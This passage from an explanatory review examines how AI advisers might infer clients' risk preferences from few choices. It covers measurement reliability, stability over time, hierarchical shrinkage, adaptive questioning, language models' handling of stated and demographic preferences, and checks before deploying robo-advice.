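For behavioural tasks, the result of this correction depends heavily on the estimates used. Frey and colleagues retested 109 people after six months and found an average correlation of 0.46 between their two scores on the same task. With that as the reliability, the correction raises the correlation of 0.08 between different tasks to only 0.17. A review by Bagaïni and colleagues estimates a reliability of 0.25 for behavioural measures, which would raise its correlation of 0.20 to 0.80. Neither result is precise, because the averages combine different tasks and, in the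 review, different groups of people. Frey and colleagues also warn that the correction greatly inflates some correlations when reliability is low.

Noise explains less of the gap between behavioural tasks and self-descriptions. Self-descriptions have a reliability of about 0.61 in the review, so correcting for noise would raise a correlation of 0.1 with a behavioural task to about 0.26. When Frey and colleagues corrected all their correlations for noise, the gap between behavioural tasks and the other measures remained.

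Bagaïni and colleagues conclude that poor reliability is not the main cause of the disagreement, because it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in correlations across pairs of measures. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if noise lowers nearly all the correlations, it can explain why they are low without explaining much of the difference between them.

Real decisions also involve more than risk aversion, which may explain some of the disagreement. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, point to prudence as one reason why measured risk aversion predicts behaviour outside the laboratory unevenly. Prudence leads people to save more when their future income is uncertain. In the utility formula used here, relative prudence always equals rho plus 1, so an adviser that estimates rho from lotteries and applies it to retirement saving assumes the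 client's prudence without observing it. People also make different mistakes in different tasks, and these can look like differences in preference.

### The same person a year later

Pension advice also has to suit the client years after the choices it was based on. Stability over time can mean that people's average level of caution stays the same or that the same individuals remain more cautious than others, and the two are easy to confuse.

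Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2019), in *Risk Attitudes, Sample Selection and Attrition in a Longitudinal Field Experiment*, studied how stable risk attitudes were over time in Denmark. In autumn 2009, 413 adults each made 40 choices between gambles, and about half of them returned for a second round within about a year. The average Dane was risk averse both times. The correlation between individuals' risk aversion in the two rounds was 0.36 under expected utility and 0.69 under rank-dependent utility, which also allows for weighted probabilities.

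Both figures come from the same answers, so how stable a person looks depends on the theory used to interpret them. In expected utility theory, all caution comes from the curve of the utility function. If part of someone's caution actually comes from how they weigh probabilities, the estimated curve may be less stable than the person is. The Danish data fit this explanation, since probability weighting was more stable than the utility curve.

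Estimates can also be biased because people who agree to take part differ from those who decline. Harrison and colleagues invited 1,996 people and offered some of them a larger fee. They also had population records for those who declined, which is rare, so they could estimate how participants differed from everybody else and correct for it. Without the correction, their estimate of the average Dane's risk aversion in the first round, under expected utility theory, would have been about twice as high, even though the participants looked typical in age, sex and marital status. An AI adviser that takes its prior from experimental volunteers could start with a similar error.

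The review by Bagaïni and colleagues, which covers much longer periods, found that people's descriptions of their own risk attitudes become less similar to their earlier ones as the years pass, and are most stable in middle age. Behavioural measures give inconsistent results even when repeated after a short interval, and the length of the interval matters less than it does for self-descriptions. Much of their instability is therefore measurement noise rather than a change in the person. Measures with several questions were considerably more reliable than those with one, so a longer choice history can help reduce this noise.

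Practice can also change a person's answers without changing what they want. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 students in Bari choose between gambles, play 24 unpaid practice rounds with real dice, and choose again. Two of the four methods asked students to pick one gamble from a short menu, and the other two used longer lists of paired choices like Holt and Laury's. Three methods showed no systematic shift towards safer or riskier choices, and the fourth, one of the short menus, showed a borderline shift towards more risk.

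Individual students did change their answers. Those who made mistakes when recording the practice results for the longer lists were more likely to choose more cautiously afterwards, but mistakes on the short menus showed no such pattern. Caferra and colleagues interpret this as evidence that poor understanding of a complex task affects the preferences it appears to reveal. With 97 students and average payments of about 5 euros, the experiment can't rule out that practice also helped some of them learn what they liked. Either way, if a client's answers to a complicated questionnaire become more cautious, an adviser shouldn't assume that the client now wants a safer pension.

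### Why more choices of one kind don't settle the matter

Suppose rho averages 0.5 for both lotteries and pensions, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between people. Suppose also that the correlation between the two is 0.3, about the same as between health and short-term disability insurance. The table shows how uncertain an adviser would remain about a client's pension rho after learning more about their lottery rho, again assuming bell curves.

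| Uncertainty about the lottery rho | Uncertainty about the pension rho |
|---|---|
| 0.40 (no choices seen) | 0.400 |
| 0.20 | 0.386 |
| 0.05 | 0.382 |
| 0 (known exactly) | 0.382 |

The first rough estimate provides most of the small benefit, and hundreds more lottery choices would barely change the pension advice. The correlation between the two kinds of disability insurance is higher, at 0.77. Knowing one rho exactly would then reduce the uncertainty about the other to 0.26, which is useful but still far from certainty.

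To measure how strongly lottery choices correlate with other risky decisions, researchers have to observe many people making both. One client's lottery choices can't reveal this correlation, however many there are. For the same reason, a language model that perfectly predicts a client's next 25 lottery choices has shown only that it can predict that client's lottery choices.

If an adviser assumes that a person has the same attitude to risk in lotteries and pensions, seeing more lottery choices can make its pension advice more confident without making it much more accurate. After 125 lottery choices, it might estimate Ana's rho at 0.2 with almost no uncertainty and recommend a pension on that basis. Under the assumptions above, the best estimate of her pension rho would be 0.41, give or take 0.38.

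## Getting better recommendations from few choices

An adviser that has seen only five of Ana's choices can learn from other people's choices and can usually ask her a sixth question. It can also read what she has written about herself, or leave the calculation to a program that does it better. Each of these methods can improve recommendations on average but make them worse for some clients.

### Borrowing from other people

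Hierarchical Bayesian estimation treats each client's rho as a draw from a population. It uses all clients' choices to estimate the distribution of rho in that population and each client's rho at the same time. The population distribution serves as the prior for each client.

Suppose rho averages 0.5 across clients, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a client's own choices give an estimate with a standard error of 0.4. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average:

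estimate = w × (client's own estimate) + (1 - w) × (population average)

w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation between people and e is the standard error of the client's own estimate. In this case w is one half, so a client whose choices alone give a rho of 0.9 gets an estimate of 0.7. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. With sixteen times as many choices, e would typically fall to 0.1 and the estimate would be 0.88.

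Across all clients, shrinkage cuts the typical error from 0.40 to 0.28. Estimates become more accurate for people near the average but less accurate for people with unusual preferences.

| True rho | Average estimate after shrinkage | Typical error, own choices only | Typical error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
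| 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

About one client in twelve would be better off if the adviser used only their own choices. The advice each of these clients gets also tends to err in the same direction, too bold for very cautious clients and too cautious for very bold ones. The harm from a single budget choice can be small. For example, at prices of 2 and 6 dollars, someone with a rho of 1.3 who followed advice meant for a rho of 0.9 would lose about 2%.

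In *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2020) applied this method to the 111 students who had answered Harrison and Ng's 80 questions. Fitting each student separately had failed for nine students under every model, and for another 22 under the most general version of rank-dependent utility, because the search did not converge on a single best set of values. The hierarchical method produced an estimate for everyone because it averages over many possible values, giving more weight to those that fit the student's choices and are common in the group. For most of the remaining students the two methods roughly agreed, and where they differed sharply, the separate fit had produced an extreme value.

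The same students had decided 24 times whether to buy full insurance against a loss. Gao and colleagues calculated the surplus from each decision, as Monroe did for simulated people. Under the hierarchical estimates, surplus gains and losses of more than 5 dollars on a single decision almost disappeared, and students seemed to have captured more of the available surplus, even though their decisions were identical in both analyses. The assessment of their decisions therefore depends heavily on the estimates, and this result can't show which assessment is right because nobody knows the students' true preferences.

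Borrowing also reduces the number of questions each person has to answer. Gao and colleagues gave the estimator a random 20, 40 or 60 of each student's 80 choices and recalculated the share of surplus captured. The results correlated at 0.79, 0.90 and 0.97 with those from all 80 choices. This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the short versions because their choices are among the 80. A correlation also can't detect shrinkage, since it would still be perfect if every estimate moved halfway to the average.

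The prior has to come from the population being advised. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, found that about half of Americans are loss tolerant, meaning that they give losses less weight than equal gains, while student samples mostly look loss averse. An adviser that took its prior from students would start with the wrong assumption for about half of its American clients. Gao and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to design health insurance for rural Ethiopia knowing only the preferences of American students. Local experiments with money would give a better prior, and local experiments with health outcomes would give an even better one.

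### Choosing the next question

Suppose the adviser knows that a client is either Ana, who values an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing at 42 dollars, or someone with a rho of 0.8, who values it at 3 dollars. Offering a sure 20 dollars instead of the gamble would separate them, because Ana would gamble and the other client would take the money. Both clients would take a sure 60 dollars, so that offer wouldn't separate them. With the choice noise from the earlier example (a theta of 0.125 per dollar), the adviser would identify the client correctly 92% of the time with the 20-dollar offer, but only 55% of the time with the 60-dollar offer.

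Adaptive methods repeat this comparison after every answer. They update the posterior, then ask the question expected to narrow it most. Toubia, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, combined adaptive questions with a hierarchical prior, so their method uses information about other people both to choose questions and to interpret answers. In an online experiment, it predicted what people would pay for gambles they had not seen before significantly better than a standard set of choice lists that took about as long, roughly three minutes. Toubia and colleagues calculated every possible path through the questions in advance, so the survey only had to look up the next question in a table.

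*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* reports that in simulations a similar method was about twice as accurate as established ones. If that means half the error, the gain is large, because halving the error by ordinary questioning usually takes about four times as many questions. In a survey of 2,000 Americans, the method was also faster, and its estimates were more accurate and more stable over time.

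A drawback of adaptive questioning is that how informative a question is depends on the theory the method assumes. A method that assumes expected utility will choose the questions that best estimate rho, and may never ask one that would reveal disappointment aversion or a rule of thumb. A fixed list of varied questions wastes more of the client's time but is more likely to reveal something the designer didn't expect. Adaptive questioning also doesn't help an adviser who has only a record of past purchases and can't ask questions.

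### When a question is worth asking

Learning more about a client doesn't always improve the advice. If the client has to choose between the gamble and a sure 60 dollars, the adviser doesn't need to know which of the two candidates the client is. If the alternative is a sure 20 dollars and the candidates are equally likely, the best recommendation without knowing which is to gamble, which costs the cautious client 17 dollars. Knowing which candidate the client is would then be worth 8.50 dollars on average. If the alternative is a sure 35 dollars, it would be worth 3.50 dollars.

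Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this calculation into language-model assistants:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer - expected value of the best action now

The assistant asks a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the inconvenience to the user. To estimate this benefit, the language model assigns a probability to each possible preference and predicts how a user with each preference would answer. It updates the probabilities after each answer.

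The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, shopping and a version of the flight task in which the assistant could ask questions after seeing five past choices. The method matched or beat the best of several simpler rules in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned those rules to each condition. One such rule was to keep asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

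The two losses came when the penalty for asking questions was high. In a test that mixed animal guessing with diagnosis, the method scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, against 3.65 for the best simple rule. With a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and with 0.20 it scored -0.96, when asking nothing would have scored zero. A correct calculation should not score below zero on average, since it can always choose to ask nothing. The model was probably overestimating how much the answers would help, and an assistant that did the same would annoy a busy client with too many questions.

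Another approach trains the model to ask better questions. In *Ask to Be Sure*, Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had a small, 1-billion-parameter model recommend films. They measured its uncertainty by repeating the same request for recommendations and checking how much the lists varied. They rewarded the model for a question if the lists varied less after the user's reply. Sometimes the most informative question was what the user thought of a few suggested films.

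The training helped modestly. In conversations with simulated users, the untrained model found the right film 22% of the time on one dataset and 25% on the other. Training with a rival reward, based partly on another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, raised this to 27% and 30%. The best versions of the uncertainty reward raised it to 28% and 33%.

This reward has a serious weakness for risk advice because it measures the model's certainty rather than whether its advice is right. GPT-5's default advice, to put everything into the cheaper asset, hardly varies, so by this measure there is almost nothing to learn about Ben even before he makes his first choice.

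### What clients say about themselves

Clients can also describe their preferences in words. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, a written description was about as useful to the model as two carefully selected choices. But a preference stated early in a long conversation may not affect later advice.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 everyday preferences, each paired with a request whose obvious answer would conflict with it. For example, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. Unrelated conversation separated the preference from the request, and some tests added a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's earlier preference. The table shows how often answers from three 2024 models fit the preference when the user asked about restaurants.

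| Model | After 10 turns | With a reminder | After 300 turns | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, a reminder helped Gemini a lot, which shows that it could still find the preference but didn't apply it unprompted. After 300 turns, a reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude. Asking models to criticise and revise their own answers generally worked less well than the plain reminder. Looking up the relevant part of the conversation and placing it next to the request worked best for most models.

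The models had more trouble following preferences that users revealed by accepting or rejecting options than preferences users stated. An easy precaution for an adviser is to store the client's stated or inferred risk attitude separately and insert it into the prompt whenever it matters. The models in this test are old, and newer ones may need less help.

### What models guess from a description

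When a client has said nothing about risk, a system may fall back on age, sex or income. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models the age, sex, education, income and city of 1,307 real people and asked the models to predict those people's choices between gambles. The researchers then estimated the average rho from the real choices and from the predicted ones.

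| City | Real participants | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o made people look too cautious in every city. One of the Sydney gambles offered an even chance of 20 or 0.50. Someone with the real average rho would value it at about 7.30, while someone with GPT-4o's average would value it at about 1.70. o1-mini was closer in all four cities, although only barely in Dhaka. It made people in Hong Kong look too bold. Translating the prompt into Chinese made the estimates for Hong Kong and Nanjing worse, and raised GPT-4o's figure for Nanjing from 0.36 to 0.95.

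Richer descriptions don't necessarily fix this. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) used 400 invented people, half men and half women, with jobs, hobbies and political views. Llama 3 8B classed 94.5% of the women as risk averse, but only 24.5% of the men. For OLMo 2 7B, the figures were 90% and 16%. The researchers count this as a success because women are more risk averse on average in many studies. But a difference in averages doesn't justify giving nearly every woman the same label. Doing so would put Ana, who is only mildly cautious, in the same group as someone with a rho of 1.3.

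The labels were also poor predictors of what the models would do. When Liu, Yang and Tam had the same models choose between gambles and sure amounts on behalf of each person, the differences between men and women disappeared. Gao and colleagues found that adding personal characteristics to their prior made no substantive difference either, although the students in their study were fairly similar.

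### Training a model to have a risk attitude

Liu, Yang and Tam then used direct preference optimisation to try to make the choices match the descriptions. This method trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the other. For a person labelled risk-seeking, the preferred answer might describe the thrill of gambling, and the other a preference for safety. The labels were the model's earlier predictions, so the training could reinforce the stereotypes behind them.

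They tested the result on new descriptions that made each person's attitude to gains and losses obvious. Most of the estimates moved in the right direction, but not far enough. For people described as cautious about both gains and losses, the weight Llama gave to losses rose from 0.32 to 0.55. A weight of 1 treats losses and gains alike, so a cautious person's weight should be above 1. The curve for gains hardly changed, and its rho was still about -0.2, which on its own implies a taste for risk. In the published version, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) claim an improvement only for the parameters for losses.

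Training on choices may work better than training on statements. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) trained models on lottery choices that fitted a chosen utility function. The model trained to be the most risk-seeking scored highest for financial risk-taking on a standard questionnaire, but the training had little effect on its answers about other kinds of risk. That may be an advantage, since people's risk attitudes also differ greatly between domains. The drawback is that an adviser would need a separately trained model for each level of risk aversion.

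### Passing the choices to an estimator

A language model can leave the inference to a separate program. The model turns a client's records into a table of options and choices. The program uses the table to estimate rho and beta, calculate the best portfolio and report how uncertain the estimate is. The language model then explains the result. Such a program would recover both of Carla's parameters from her two purchases. If the prices were then 3 and 5 dollars, it would recommend 20.1 units of the cheaper asset and 8.0 of the other, which is what she would choose herself.

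The budget experiments suggest that this could help most with disappointment aversion. Kim and colleagues found that the beta recovered from GPT-5's advice to a customer like Carla stayed near zero even after 125 choices. The three standard machine-learning methods generally recovered both parameters from the same histories. With support vector regression, the welfare loss after 125 choices was less than 5% of the loss after five choices for most types of customer.

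However, these customers never made mistakes, and they followed the formula exactly. With real people choosing between gambles, Ellis and Huang's estimator was only about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.5, so handing the choices to the estimator would have improved accuracy very little. The evidence for handing over the final step is better, since doing so made Gemini 1.5 Pro more accurate in the flight task. These experiments test the parts of a combined system separately, and the whole system could still fail if the language model misreads a record or leaves out an option that the client turned down.

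Automated investment services, known as robo-advisers, are an obvious place to use such a system. Kim and colleagues note that they typically rely on simple questionnaires, and suggest learning from choices instead. A client's existing portfolio is one such choice. In a standard model of investing, the share that a person puts into stocks is

share in stocks = expected extra return / (rho × variance of returns)

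Suppose stocks return 5 percentage points more than safe assets on average, with a standard deviation of 18%. A client who holds 60% in stocks then appears to have a rho of about 2.6, and the robo-adviser will recommend 60%. But if the client expects an extra return of only 3 points, the same portfolio implies a rho of about 1.5, and someone with that rho who knew the true figure would want to hold only stocks. Watching the client for longer wouldn't show which rho was right if the mistaken belief stayed the same, but asking what return the client expects might.

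### Checks before use

Kim and colleagues recommend testing a system on choices that weren't used to fit it, and measuring how much worse off its advice would leave people. One client's history is too short to measure accuracy this way. If a system's true accuracy is 74%, its score on five held-out choices will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. With one held-out choice from each of 500 clients, the typical error is about 2 points. A perfect score wouldn't show that the advice is good, because a system can predict Ana's choices perfectly and still repeat her misreading of the odds in its advice.

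The score also needs baselines for comparison. One baseline is to give everyone the same advice, since a system that can't beat it isn't personalising usefully. Another is a standard estimator given the same choices. If the estimator does well and the language model doesn't, the problem is the language model. If both do badly, the choices may contain too little information, and a better model probably won't help.

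Averages can hide the people a system serves worst. An average welfare loss of 3% could mean 3% for everybody, or 30% for one client in ten and nothing for the rest. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest reporting results for each type of preference and highlighting the worst. Simulated customers help here because a developer can create as many with unusual preferences as the test requires.

A developer should also test whether recommendations change with details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the options, their labels or the language of the prompt. If a recommendation changes much, the system is responding to something other than the client's preferences. The same is true if its estimates vary widely depending on which of the client's choices it is given. Dominated recommendations are easier to catch, because a short program can reject them before the client sees them.

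When a check fails, Kim and colleagues suggest asking the client for more information or falling back on conservative advice. But conservative advice also reduces welfare. The table shows the loss, in certainty equivalents, from three possible fallbacks when the assets cost 2.50 and 5 dollars.

| Fallback | Ana (rho of 0.2) | Ben (rho of 0.45) | Client with a rho of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the cheaper asset | 1.5% | 25% | 100% |
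| Equal amounts of both | 22% | 12% | 4% |
| 28 units of the cheaper asset, 6 of the other | 5% | 0% | 15% |

Equal amounts are best for the most cautious of the three clients, but with them Ana loses more than a fifth of the value she would get from her own choice. The mixed portfolio has the smallest worst-case loss, at 15%. Which fallback does the least harm overall depends on how many clients of each kind the adviser has, so the adviser needs a good estimate of that mix even when it has learned nothing about a particular client.
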